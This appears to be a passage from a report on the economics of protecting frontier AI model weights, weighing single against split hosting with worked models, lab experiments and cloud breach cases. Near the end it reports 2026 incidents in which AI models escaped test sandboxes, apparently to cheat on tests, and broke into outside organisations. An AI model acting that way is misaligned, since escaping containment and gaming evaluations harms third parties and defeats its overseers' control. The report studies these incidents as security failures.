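Even an owner with perfect control over its staff would protect the weights only up to the point that suits its own business. In the worked example, let a theft also cause $300 million of external harm on top of the $100 million private loss. The best outcome for everyone together now requires effort on each job to rise until another unit costs as much as it saves, which is $4 million:

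0.2e = 0.01 × 400, so e = 20

The chance of a theft is 10 per cent with 20 units on each job, 40 per cent under a single owner and 45 per cent under an even split. Merging the two companies therefore closes five points, or one seventh, of the 35-point gap between an even split and 20 units on each job.

If the private loss is L and the external harm is H, a merger closes L/(L + 2H) of the gap. This share does not depend on how much effort costs or how well it works, provided both jobs are alike and the best outcome still leaves some risk. A merger closes half the gap when the external harm is half the private loss, and less when the harm is greater. The merger does somewhat better when measured in money, because the first units of effort are the cheapest. It reduces the total expected cost of theft and effort, including the harm to outsiders, from about $181 million to $165 million. The minimum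 is $120 million, so the merger achieves about 27 per cent of the possible saving.

The one-seventh figure comes from assuming that the fortieth unit of effort removes as much risk as the first. The next table shows results for the other models used so far, with the same losses and equal stakes for the two companies.

| Model | Two companies | One owner | One owner who also pays for external harm | Share of gap that merging closes |
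|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 45% | 40% | 10% | 14% |
| Same, with costs that rise with the cube of effort | 43% | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| Lottery against a state that values the weights at $400 million, efforts add up | 89% | 80% | 50% | 23% |
| Each unit removes 63% of the remaining risk, efforts add up | 2% | 1% | 0.25% | 57% |
| Same, but weakest link (best equilibrium) | 2% | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |

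The 57 per cent figure is hard to believe for a state attacker, because it comes from a model in which less than $5 million of effort cuts the chance of a theft to 1 per cent. The lottery model fits such an attacker better. So if defences are additive and the external harm is three times the private loss, a merger might close between a seventh and a quarter of the gap.

However, common ownership would make a government's task simpler. In the worked example, the government would have to fine a single owner $300 million after a theft to bring that owner to 20 units on each job. With two companies that each bear $50 million, it would have to fine each company $350 million.

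### Can anyone estimate the external harm?

The $300 million figure is invented, and no reliable estimate seems to exist. The cost of training is a poor guide because it measures what a thief saves. It doesn't measure the developer's loss, since the developer still has its model, or the damage a thief could do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens the risks of stolen weights to those of weights that developers publish deliberately, except that a stolen model might come with none of the mitigations. An analyst could therefore start to estimate the harm from a theft by asking how much more damage the stolen model would allow than the best model anyone can already download. The answer would depend on how long the stolen model stayed ahead. It might be possible to price small frauds and routine hacking this way. But the largest losses would come from rare disasters, such as a biological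 attack carried out with the model's help, and there is no record of past thefts from which to estimate how likely those are.

A lost national lead raises a different difficulty, because one country's loss may be another's gain. The developer's government would count the whole loss as harm, while an economist counting costs worldwide would subtract some of the thief's gain. Everyone could still end up worse off if, as *AI Security Priorities* warns, a theft makes countries race harder.

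Some of the benefit of better security may also be lost if thieves turn to other companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, notes that a company that strengthens its defences can make others more attractive targets. If a thief who failed at one developer then stole an equally valuable model elsewhere half the time, preventing a $400 million theft would save only $200 million on average. In the worked example, the best effort would then be 10 units on each job and the chance of a theft would be 30 per cent, so a merger would close a third of the gap. Safeguards that developers share have the opposite effect, as in the earlier spillover example.

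Comparing the two shortfalls may not require a precise figure for external harm. In the worked example, external harm becomes the larger problem once it exceeds half the private loss. If a model is valuable enough for a foreign intelligence service to spend years trying to steal it, the external harm very likely exceeds that threshold.

### How much better a host would have to be

The comparison so far has assumed that a developer could run a data centre as securely as a host. Let one unit of the host's effort instead lower the chance of a theft by k percentage points, while a unit of the developer's in-house effort still lowers it by one. With the loss split evenly, the host stops where

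0.2e = 0.5k, so e = 2.5k

Its effort removes k × 2.5k = 2.5k² points, and the developer's removes 2.5. A developer that does both jobs itself removes 10. Split hosting gives the same chance of a theft when

2.5 + 2.5k² = 10, so k = √3 ≈ 1.73

The term is squared because a better host gets more from each unit and so supplies more units. Put differently, the host has to provide a given amount of protection at a third of the developer's cost.

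This threshold depends heavily on the liability clause. If the host bears a share h of the loss, the condition becomes k² = 1 + 1/h. A host that bears a tenth of the loss has to be 3.3 times as effective as the developer, while a host that bears all of it has to be 1.4 times as effective. The shape of the cost curve matters less. If costs rose with the cube of effort and the companies split the loss evenly, the host would have to be about 1.5 times as effective. The calculation also requires security to depend on the sum of the two efforts. Under weakest link, where security depends on the lower of the two efforts, two equally skilled companies with equal stakes can match a single owner in the best equilibrium.

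The companies would choose split hosting at a smaller host advantage than this. With an even split, their joint cost falls below a single owner's $45 million once the host is 1.29 times as effective. If the host's advantage is between 1.29 and 1.73, split hosting saves the companies money but makes the weights easier to steal than under a single owner.

The comparison is with a developer that builds a data centre without the host's skills. If the developer instead merged with a host 1.73 times as effective and the merged company kept those skills, the chance of a theft would be 30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if the two stayed separate. Grossman and Hart's warning applies here, because the people with those skills may invest less in them once they work for somebody else.

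A large host could plausibly have such an advantage, because it can spread the cost of specialist staff and round-the-clock monitoring over many tenants and learn from attacks on all of them. It may also have more reason to work hard, because one improvement to a building or a hypervisor protects several clients. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) reports an earlier finding that a security provider with many clients takes account of these spillovers, which each client would ignore if it acted alone. If three similar developers shared a host that bore half the loss from each theft, every unit of its effort on their common defences would save it $1.5 million. It would supply 7.5 units, and each developer's chance of a theft would be 40 per cent even if the host were no more skilled than the developers. However, that earlier work also found that clients want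 to hand over their security only when there are few of them. Keeping three sets of weights in one place would also justify a more expensive attack.

For a single client, both skill and stake fit into one condition. Split hosting at least matches a developer that hosts itself when

developer's stake + k² × host's stake ≥ $200 million

The host's stake includes anything it would lose from a theft, such as damages, the value of any shares it owns in the developer, or business from other customers. As in the earlier case of a developer that leaves after a theft, an equally skilled host that pays no refund needs only $100 million at stake. A big cloud company could lose that much if a small fraction of its customers left, which gives some support to the view that hosts have strong reputational reasons to invest in security.

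The host would lose cloud customers only if they heard about the theft and blamed the host for it. If that happened after one theft in ten, the lost business would have to be worth $1 billion to have the same effect. A developer that hosts its own models also has a reputation to protect, although it has no cloud customers to lose.

Reputation also depends on what customers notice. Most of a host's customers care about outages and leaks of their own data. The work that prevents those leaks, such as fixing the hypervisor, also protects model weights. But these customers don't need an isolated enclave that could hold off a foreign intelligence service for years, and few would leave a host that lacked one.

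## Laboratory experiments on shared effort and shared liability

The models so far assume that each party works only as hard as its own interest requires. Economists have tested that assumption by having volunteers, mostly students, play simplified versions of these games for money.

### A test of warranties

In *Double Moral Hazard* (University of Trento, 1999), Coricelli and Luini tested the theory of warranties on undergraduates in Siena. In their first experiment, a seller with a high- or low-quality product decided whether to offer a warranty, and a buyer who could not see the quality decided whether to maintain the product. Buyers earned 1,250 lire for maintaining a high-quality product or neglecting a low-quality one, and 750 lire otherwise.

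Sellers offered a warranty on all 18 high-quality products but on only three of the nine low-quality ones. A developer might therefore be able to infer something about a host's security from its willingness to accept liability. But product quality was random in this experiment, so the sellers had no hidden effort to withhold.

The second experiment more closely resembled the developer's side of the problem. Three students bid for a durable product with a refund warranty of zero, two, three or five periods. The winner learned the product's quality, then chose in each period whether to pay for maintenance. Good maintenance added two periods to the potential life of both high-quality and low-quality products, but low-quality products were more likely to break early.

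| Product | Good maintenance with a warranty | Good maintenance without one |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 84% | 80% |
| Low quality | 63% | 83% |

The second row fits the theory's prediction that a refund makes the buyer less careful. A developer might also take less care if it knew its host was weak and expected compensation. But the overall effect of a warranty was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.40), and each market had only three members.

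Coricelli and Luini concluded that the shortest warranty was the most efficient. Their evidence was that sales under it responded to bids and experience in a regular way, but sales without any warranty did too. More importantly, a computer sold the goods, so nobody chose their initial quality, and the experiment tested moral hazard only among buyers, despite the paper's title.

### Sharing the proceeds of hidden effort

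A much larger experiment tested free riding in teams. Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, recruited 408 students at New York University, who earned about $14 to $15 each. In most of the games, students worked in anonymous groups of six. Each student chose an effort e between 0 and 100, at a cost of e²/100 points. The group's output was the sum of the six efforts plus a random number between −40 and 40, and the group earned 1.5 points for each unit of output. Students saw their group's output after each round but never anyone else's effort.

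The group did best if everyone chose an effort of 75. When the members shared revenue equally, each kept only a sixth of what an extra unit of effort earned, so a selfish student would choose 12.5 whatever the others did. Average effort started at about 35, about a third of the way from 12.5 to 75, and fell to about 19, about a tenth of the way, by the 25th round.

Two companies should do better than six students, because with two members in this game, each would keep half of the extra revenue. The selfish choice would then be 37.5, half the best level, as in the worked example with an even split. The experiment suggests that two companies might start above the selfish choice and drift down towards it.

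Nalbantian and Schotter then changed the payment rule and kept everything else the same.

| Payment rule | Predicted effort | What the students did |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of revenue | 12.5 | Fell from about 35 to 19 |
| Shares only if output reaches 450, otherwise about one point each | 75 | Effort dropped after repeated failures |
| Two teams compete, and the loser pays the winner 360 points | 75 | Highest average effort of the group schemes |
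| High wage, lost if a 70% check finds effort below 75 | 75 | Median of about 75 |
| The same, with a 30% check | 0 | Median near zero once students had experience |

The second rule resembles the budget-breaking schemes in the theory of teams, which take money away from everyone after a failure. It did badly in this experiment, and luck helps to explain why. Even if all six students chose 75, bad luck would push output below 450 in about half the rounds. On average, each would earn only 3.5 points a round, compared with 17 if everyone shirked under equal sharing. A developer and a host could similarly object that a penalty for every theft would sometimes punish them for bad luck. But luck was not the whole explanation, because competing teams still did better than teams under this rule when Nalbantian and Schotter lowered the target or removed the random number.

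A developer that used two hosts could create a similar competition between them by paying more to the one with better inspection results. But Nalbantian and Schotter warn that competition can discourage cooperation between groups that depend on each other. Two rival hosts might, for example, stop warning each other about attacks.

The monitoring results followed the theory closely, although only 30 students took part. A student who worked gave up 56.25 points in effort to protect a wage 93.75 points higher than the alternative, so working was worthwhile only if the chance of a check exceeded 60 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance, the wage difference would have had to double to give the same incentive. The earlier contract that penalised a host for missing its security threshold involves the same trade-off between the chance of a check and the size of the penalty.

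These results are also relevant to single-owner hosting, because the monitored students resemble employees on a fixed wage. They supplied the effort an owner would want when checks were frequent, but when checks were infrequent, experienced students supplied almost none, less than the students who shared revenue in groups of six. A company that owns its data centre but rarely inspects its guards could therefore lose the advantage of common ownership.

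Past experience also mattered. Groups that had averaged less than 10 units at the end of equal sharing began the next scheme about 19 units below groups that had averaged between 30 and 40. A better contract may therefore work slowly if the developer and the host already suspect each other of shirking. But students who moved to equal sharing soon shirked, whatever they had done before.

### Weakest links

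Weakest-link games have many equilibria, and Varian and Hirshleifer both expected the best one to prevail. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested that expectation in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*.

Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each student received a fixed 60 cents plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, and paid 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

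Within a few rounds, the lowest effort in every large group fell to 1. When the same two students played each other repeatedly, however, most pairs reached the best equilibrium, 7.

The payoffs explain why group size matters so much. Raising effort by one step costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents if everyone else does the same, so it pays only if the chance of that is above a half. A student in a pair therefore needs to be just over 50 per cent sure of the other, while a student in a group of 15 would have to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the other 14, if they choose independently. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, also attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what others will do. He thinks standard refinements of equilibrium theory fail to explain the pattern.

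A developer and a host are a pair, so these results give some support to Varian's optimism. That support is weakened because students learned the lowest effort after every round. A student who had chosen 7 and saw a minimum of 4 knew exactly what the partner had done, whereas a developer does not get that information about its host's guards. The real group is also larger than two, because chip makers and contractors can be weak links.

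*The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination* (Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel, 2002) found that competition also helped groups coordinate on more efficient outcomes. Two groups played the same kind of game, and the one with the higher minimum won. Competition between rival pairs of developers and hosts might similarly improve their security if customers could compare it.

### Protection against losses that may never come

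Low effort always lowered the payoff in the weakest-link game, whereas poor security only makes a loss more likely. Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009) examined this difference in *Bayesian Analysis of Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, using an experiment on interdependent security. Pairs of players repeatedly decided whether to invest in protection, and a player who invested could still suffer a loss if the other did not. Losses were certain in some games and depended on chance in others.

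Players cooperated much more when the consequences were certain. When losses depended on chance, players responded both to what their partner had done and to whether they had just suffered a loss. This matters for model weights because a developer and a host may go for years without a detected theft. If they behaved like these players, they would cooperate less than games with certain payoffs suggest, and might change their effort because of luck.

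### Guarantees and moral preferences

Many people keep promises even when they could earn more by breaking them. Andreoni (2018), in *Satisfaction Guaranteed*, measured how far this protects a buyer from a seller's moral hazard. He had 160 students play ten rounds each, with a different partner every round. The buyer and seller each started a round with 100 cents. The buyer could pass any amount to the seller, the experimenter tripled it, and the seller chose how much to return. A purely selfish seller would return nothing, so a buyer who expected this would pass nothing.

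Andreoni compared this basic game with three kinds of refund guarantee. A refund gave both players their original 100 cents.

| Condition | Average passed | Average returned |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 45 | 41 |
| Compulsory guarantee, always enforced | 72 | 113 |
| Seller chooses to offer an enforced guarantee | 82 | 110 |
| Seller chooses to offer a guarantee but need not honour it | 56 | 73 |

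The first row shows much more trust and honesty than predicted for selfish players, although buyers still lost a little on average. Enforced guarantees made buyers considerably better off. Sellers could no longer keep almost everything, because buyers often demanded refunds when they thought the division was unfair, even if doing so cost them money.

Sellers who offered the unenforced guarantee returned about 1.3 times what buyers had passed to them, compared with 0.9 times in the game without guarantees. The guarantee seems to have made sellers more generous, but when disappointed buyers asked for refunds, sellers honoured only 7 of 40 requests.

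A buyer who passed the full 100 cents to every seller with an unenforced guarantee would have earned 128 cents on average, but about 15 per cent of the time would have ended with only 32. A shopper can spread that risk over many small purchases, whereas a developer can lose the whole model in one theft. A host's unenforceable assurance might therefore improve its average conduct but still give the developer too little protection against a serious lapse.

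In Andreoni's game, only the seller exerted hidden effort, and buyers saw exactly what they got back, whereas a developer may never notice a theft.

### Talk and track records

Communication can raise effort, but its effect depends on the setting. Nalbantian and Schotter cite 1977 work by Dawes and colleagues in which talking to each other greatly changed people's behavior in games about contributing to a common good. By contrast, Andreoni describes a trust experiment by Bracht and Feltovich in which the seller's messages had no effect, but letting buyers see the seller's previous action had a strong effect.

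Coricelli and Luini describe a similar result from a market experiment by Lynch and colleagues, in which sellers chose quality before trading and low-quality goods took over the market. Truthful advertising solved the problem, but telling buyers who the sellers were did not. These results suggest relying on verified information about a host's past work rather than on its reputation or assurances. Talk between two security teams that work together every day could still help, because it is closer to the discussions Dawes studied than to a sales message.

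### From students to companies

A developer and its host have several advantages over the students: there are only two of them, they can write contracts, and they expect to deal with each other for years. Repeated dealings help, but a fixed end date can weaken that benefit. In Engle-Warnick and Slonim's repeated trust games between the same partners, trust eroded less when players did not know which round would be the last. A hosting contract that both sides expect to renew should therefore support more effort than one that both expect to end.

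Lawyers can provide some of the enforcement that made Andreoni's guarantees work. But they can also negotiate liability caps and dispute who caused a theft, which would make the contract more like his unenforced condition.

Moral preferences may transfer less well from the laboratory. Andreoni describes a series of studies in which John List moved a game of gifts and favours from the laboratory towards a real market, and people behaved more selfishly at each step. Engineers and guards may still take pride in protecting a model, but the executives who set their budgets answer to shareholders.

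None of these experiments included an attacker who studied the defence and responded to it, or a victim outside the game who suffered when the players did too little. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have included either, or to have tested the threshold and multilateral contracts on real players.

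## Evidence from cloud breaches and market reactions

Unlike the students in those experiments, cloud companies and their clients have to keep out intruders. After a serious breach, investigators can sometimes work out what each of them did wrong. The best-known cases involve customer records and email rather than frontier model weights, but they show real companies dividing the work of defence and then arguing about whose part failed.

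### Capital One and Amazon

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied the records of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. The bank had misconfigured a firewall, so Thompson could make it send requests on her behalf, an attack called server-side request forgery. She had the firewall query AWS's metadata service, which gives temporary login credentials to software running on a rented machine. The service returned credentials because the request came from that machine. They gave her access to more of the bank's storage than Capital One probably intended.

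The bank controlled the firewall and permissions, and AWS controlled the metadata service. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden thought AWS shared the blame and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. They pointed out that Google had built in protection against forged requests in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, and that a researcher had publicly demonstrated the attack in 2014. AWS replied that the forged request "was not the primary factor". It said an intruder who got through the firewall with such broad permissions could have reached the data in several other ways.

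AWS and the senators disagreed about how the defences combined. On AWS's account, the metadata service was one of several routes past a failed firewall, so closing it would have achieved little. The senators saw it as a second layer that could have stopped the theft after the bank's layer had failed. Google and Microsoft faced the same threat and acted years earlier, which supports the senators' view, at least on whether a careful host would have closed the route. Holmström's informativeness principle supports comparing AWS with other hosts that faced the same threat.

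However, hidden effort explains this part of the case poorly. Security experts had discussed the weakness at conferences for five years, so Capital One could have known about it, but the bank seems not to have looked hard enough. Willkie's *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020) reports that the bank moved its systems to the cloud around 2015 without first assessing the risks effectively.

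That finding came from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC (2020) fined Capital One $80 million, payable to the US Treasury. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes this as the OCC's first significant penalty on a bank over a data breach. The bank also reported spending more than $100 million on its response, according to ORX News. Data Breach Cost, a website with no named authors, adds a $190 million settlement with customers and puts the total above $300 million.

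The fine reduced the two companies' combined payoff, as a budget breaker would, but only the bank paid it. The bank already bore most of the loss, so the fine made the companies' stakes more unequal, and unequal stakes do the most harm under weakest-link defence.

Amazon still faced a consumer class action over the breach. In September 2020, a federal judge in Virginia rejected most of the arguments that Amazon and Capital One had made for dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020). The next year, the two sides were still arguing over whether Amazon owed those consumers a duty of care.

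In November 2019, four months after the breach became public, AWS released a second version of the metadata service. The new version requires software to obtain a token with a special kind of request before the service will answer, according to PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services*. This makes a forged request far harder to carry out. AWS kept the old version running and maintained that it was "fully secure", as quoted in inks' *Defense in depth against SSRF vulnerabilities with the EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2019).

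Customers had to opt in to the new version. AWS did not make it standard for machines launched through the quick-start menu until November 2023, and AWS (2023) scheduled the same change for new types of machine for mid-2024. In March 2024, AWS (2024) let customers make it the default for a whole account. The safer design therefore took more than four years to go from optional to nearly standard. CIO Dive reported that AWS also promised to start scanning the internet for its customers' firewall errors, which meant taking on part of the customers' job.

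### Microsoft's stolen key

The Capital One thief acted alone, whereas the official inquiry into the 2023 breach of Microsoft Exchange Online linked it to a Chinese government group. In May and June 2023 the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which conducted the inquiry, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

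Online email is a software service, so Microsoft ran nearly all of it. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token signed with a secret key, and the mail system checks the signature. Storm-0558 obtained one of these keys, created in 2016, and used it to sign its own tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process led to a major outage, so the key still worked. Microsoft also had no automatic system to alert staff to the key's age. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let Storm-0558 use it to access government and business mail as well.

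Holmström's account of employees with several tasks fits the decision to stop replacing keys, because customers notice an outage at once, while an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it.

The clients could do little to prevent this theft, but they helped detect it. The State Department had written its own rule to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule worked only because the department paid for a premium licence that included the necessary log. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged this time could have been normal, but staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft. The Commerce Department had no such licence. When it bought one after the breach, Microsoft could not supply the earlier records because it had never collected them.

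Detection therefore needed both a log from the host and an alert client. It also had large spillovers. The State Department paid for the licence and did the work, and 21 other organisations learned that someone was reading their mail. Lee and colleagues' model predicts that clients will do too little in such cases. The Commerce Department's choice not to buy the log is more surprising, because it bore a national-security loss directly, including secrets about relations with China.

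Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how Storm-0558 got the key. In September 2023 it announced that the most likely source was a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had stolen the key.

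That failure suggests that a contract would be hard to enforce if payment depended on how a thief got in. If Microsoft could not find out in nine months, a developer and a host would probably struggle too. But the Board identified the precautions that Microsoft had neglected without knowing how the key was stolen. A contract that penalises a host for missing a set standard of care, like the threshold contract described earlier, would therefore have been much easier to enforce.

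The Board compared Microsoft with its competitors. Google keeps a record of most of the credentials it issues, so it can recognise a forgery. It also replaces its keys automatically where it can. AWS signs each request in a way that authorises only that action. Oracle gives every customer a separate key pair. The Board traced these designs to a 2009 campaign of Chinese intrusions called Operation Aurora, in which Google was a victim.

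These differences are hard to explain by free riding alone, because the hosts sell similar services under similar market pressure. They also make the hosts hard to rank, since Microsoft protected its metadata service years before AWS did, but AWS had the better identity system. A developer that chose its host by general reputation could easily miss a weakness in the layer that mattered most for protecting its weights.

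The report also contains some evidence about single-owner hosting. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a different group, which the US government attributes to Russian foreign intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. The group later accessed some of Microsoft's source code. Microsoft owned both the secrets and the systems that held them, so split ownership cannot explain the loss.

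Buying another company can also bring in an intruder. Microsoft bought the networking firm Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave an Affirmed engineer access to its corporate network. It believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's laptop, and the group used that access to enter Microsoft's network in 2021. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key, but it has no specific evidence. A developer that bought a data-centre company to control its security would take on the same risk.

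After the 2023 breach, Microsoft revoked the key, fixed the flaw and began issuing its keys from safer systems. It also announced a company-wide programme, the Secure Future Initiative. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, writes that he has seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve. The Board told hosts to stop charging extra for basic security logs, and Microsoft made some of them cheaper or free.

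### Snowflake's customers

By June 2024, thieves had taken data from Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and other companies that used Snowflake, a cloud database service. Hudson Rock, an intelligence firm, claimed that the thieves had breached Snowflake itself. Snowflake, supported by the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike, said that the thieves had targeted customers who logged in with a single factor, such as a password. *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model* (Rich, 2024), a post on the blog of the research firm Securosis, described the dispute while investigations were still under way.

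According to Snowflake, its customers could have prevented the thefts by turning on multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. But Snowflake ran the login system and could have required it. That makes this a best-shot defence, in which one party's effort is enough, so each company may leave the job to the other. The host can usually do it more easily, because it changes one setting for everyone, but it risks annoying customers with the extra step.

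Rich did not think Snowflake had done anything wrong, but he expected it to suffer anyway. Headlines about a customer's breach name the cloud provider, and readers seldom notice a later correction. He predicted that bad publicity would lead providers to improve their default settings, and noted that AWS was starting to require multi-factor authentication for its customers' most powerful accounts. He suggested judging providers by how long they let a customer operate before requiring multi-factor authentication on all administrative accounts.

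Unfairly blaming the host for a theft can still improve security, because the host then has more to lose and so has a reason to make customers' mistakes less likely. This only works if the theft becomes public.

### Do hosts lose enough when a client is robbed?

In their 2021 essay *The Misaligned Incentives for Cloud Security*, published on Schneier on Security, Trey Herr and Bruce Schneier argued that cloud companies have too little reason to protect their users. They write that users bear most of the losses from a breach, customers rarely leave in large numbers, and the provider's share price dips only slightly and soon recovers. Customers also cannot see the design decisions that determine how secure a service is, and few could judge them anyway because cloud systems are so complex. In their view, this creates a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad and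 sellers have little reason to offer good ones. They cite work by Dan Geer and Wade Baker that found uneven security among the ten largest providers.

One reader commented on the essay that companies such as AWS and Microsoft have strong incentives to protect their platforms, and that most organisations become safer when they move there because they are bad at running data centres. Amazon made a similar claim after the Capital One breach, saying that its customers get more layers of security than they could find in their own data centres (KrebsOnSecurity, 2019). Rich had long believed that a breach affecting most of a provider's customers would destroy trust in the provider and ruin its business, but Microsoft's troubles made him wonder whether he was right.

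The Microsoft breach was close to a test of his theory. Storm-0558 could have used the stolen key to open almost any account on the service, but used it on only a small number. Microsoft remained one of the world's largest cloud companies after the breach. That supports Herr and Schneier, although customers might have reacted differently if the group had stolen the email from every account.

The essay and its critics partly address different questions. A host is probably much better at security than a typical customer, but it probably still does less than it would if it bore the whole loss. For model weights, the relevant comparison is with a frontier developer, which can hire specialists that most companies cannot afford. Such a developer would therefore benefit less from moving to the cloud than an ordinary firm does.

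Courts may also be shifting some of the loss to hosts. In October 2024, a federal court in California refused to dismiss a negligence claim against Accellion, a cloud company whose file-transfer product had allegedly exposed personal data. The court found it plausible that Accellion owed consumers a duty of care (Inside Class Actions, *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed*, 2024). A judge in South Carolina reached a similar conclusion about another cloud provider (WBK, *Consumers’ Negligence Claims Survive in Data Breach Class Action Against Cloud Provider*). In a case over a four-year breach at Marriott, five of six test claims against an outside IT contractor survived (Mealey's, 2020).

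These rulings let lawsuits continue but do not establish that anyone was negligent. They also depend on claims by consumers whose personal data was exposed, and a theft of model weights might not expose any. The obvious plaintiff against the host would be the developer, which has already agreed to the terms of its contract with the host.

### What share prices can reveal

Herr and Schneier's essay gives no sample or effect size for its claim about share prices. Economists usually test such claims with an event study. They use earlier months to estimate how a company's shares move with the market, then compare that pattern with what happened when the news came out. The difference is the abnormal return:

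AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

Here R is the company's return, Rₘ is the market's return, and α and β describe the usual relationship between them. The method works well for news that changes a company's value a lot, but a breach at a giant cloud host may barely change the host's value.

Suppose a host is worth $2 trillion and its shares typically move 1.5 per cent a day for reasons unrelated to the market. Over three days, the typical movement is about 2.6 per cent, or $52 billion. For the average abnormal return to be two standard errors from zero, a researcher would need the following number of similar breaches.

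| Loss to the host from each breach | Share of its value | Breaches needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.005% | About 1.1 million |
| $1 billion | 0.05% | About 11,000 |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | About 110 |
| $100 billion | 5% | One or two |

In the earlier worked example, a host needed $100 million at stake to match a single owner's effort, or $1 billion if customers heard about only one theft in ten. Either loss would be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in the host's share price. A small fall in the share price is therefore compatible with the host having enough at stake to protect its clients. But if stolen weights would cost the two companies $50 billion, the host would need a stake large enough for investors to notice, and an event study could show that it had less than it needed.

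It is even harder to show that a fall was temporary. Over 60 trading days, the typical movement in the example grows to about 12 per cent, so after a single breach nobody could distinguish a recovery from unrelated good news.

Studies that pool breaches at hundreds of smaller companies have much more statistical power, but most of those companies are not cloud hosts. The percentage drop in a retailer's share price after it exposed its own customers' card numbers is a poor guide to what Amazon or Microsoft would lose when an intruder steals from a client. Share prices also leave out nearly all external harm, because investors count damage to the public only if they expect the company to pay for it.

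The opposing claim, that moving to the cloud makes breaches less common, is also hard to test statistically, because companies that move differ from those that stay and because moving changes the share of breaches they notice. Suppose that 1,000 companies suffer 100 breaches a year on their own machines and notice 30 of them. After they move, breaches fall to 60 a year, but better logs let them notice 40. Recorded breaches rise by a third, although actual breaches fall by 40 per cent. A study would need independent evidence on detection, such as staged attacks before and after the move, to separate the change in breaches from the change in detection.

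### Escapes from AI tests in 2026

Frontier developers had security failures of their own in 2026, but these were failures to contain models, and nobody is reported to have stolen weights. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. They were apparently trying to cheat on the test, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

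Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported for Bloomberg that an error had given its Claude models access to the internet in a handful of the tests. The models had broken into three outside organisations as early as April without Anthropic knowing. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg that an ordinary cybersecurity company could face lawsuits and regulators after similar mistakes.

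Most of the immediate damage fell on outsiders, so these incidents illustrate external harm. They also show that a frontier developer can overlook a serious failure in its own tests for months. Detecting a theft of weights is a different task from detecting such a failure, but both would require the developer's staff to notice unusual traffic leaving its systems.

Unlike the cloud cases, Anthropic's audit includes a count of all the occasions on which something could have gone wrong. The rate was three organisations in 141,006 tests, or about one per 47,000. This is a minimum, because it includes only what the auditors recognised. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," said Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, in the Bloomberg report.

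### Why the cases do not give a rate

Capital One learned of its breach in July 2019, nearly four months after the theft, when a GitHub user warned it, according to BTW Media's *Capital One's metadata breach*. The hacker, Thompson, had been boasting online, which an intelligence service would not have done. ProSight's *Lessons from the Capital One data breach* calls the bank lucky that she was so careless.

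Microsoft also depended on luck, because Storm-0558 used its key against a client that had bought the log and written the rule needed to detect the intrusion. The group also used less sophisticated infrastructure than in the past, which made it easier to trace. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before the earliest date it could confirm. The Board recommended that hosts keep records of access to such keys for at least two years after the keys expire.

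The theft of the key was also easier to detect than the theft of model weights would be. Storm-0558 could use the key only by returning to Microsoft's systems to read mail, which left traces. A thief who has copied a model can run it on their own hardware without ever returning. The known cases therefore probably over-represent careless thieves and thefts that require repeated access, and under-represent careful thieves who copy the weights once, whom developers have most reason to fear.

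Successful defences are also missing from the public record, because a company rarely reports that a patched server or an alert guard stopped an intruder, and it may not know it was attacked. Without those cases, nobody can say whether the cloud hosts in the headlines failed in one in ten serious attacks or one in ten thousand. The same is true of companies that run their own machines, so a count of famous cloud breaches doesn't show which arrangement fails more often.

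## Evidence from contracts, audits and technical checks

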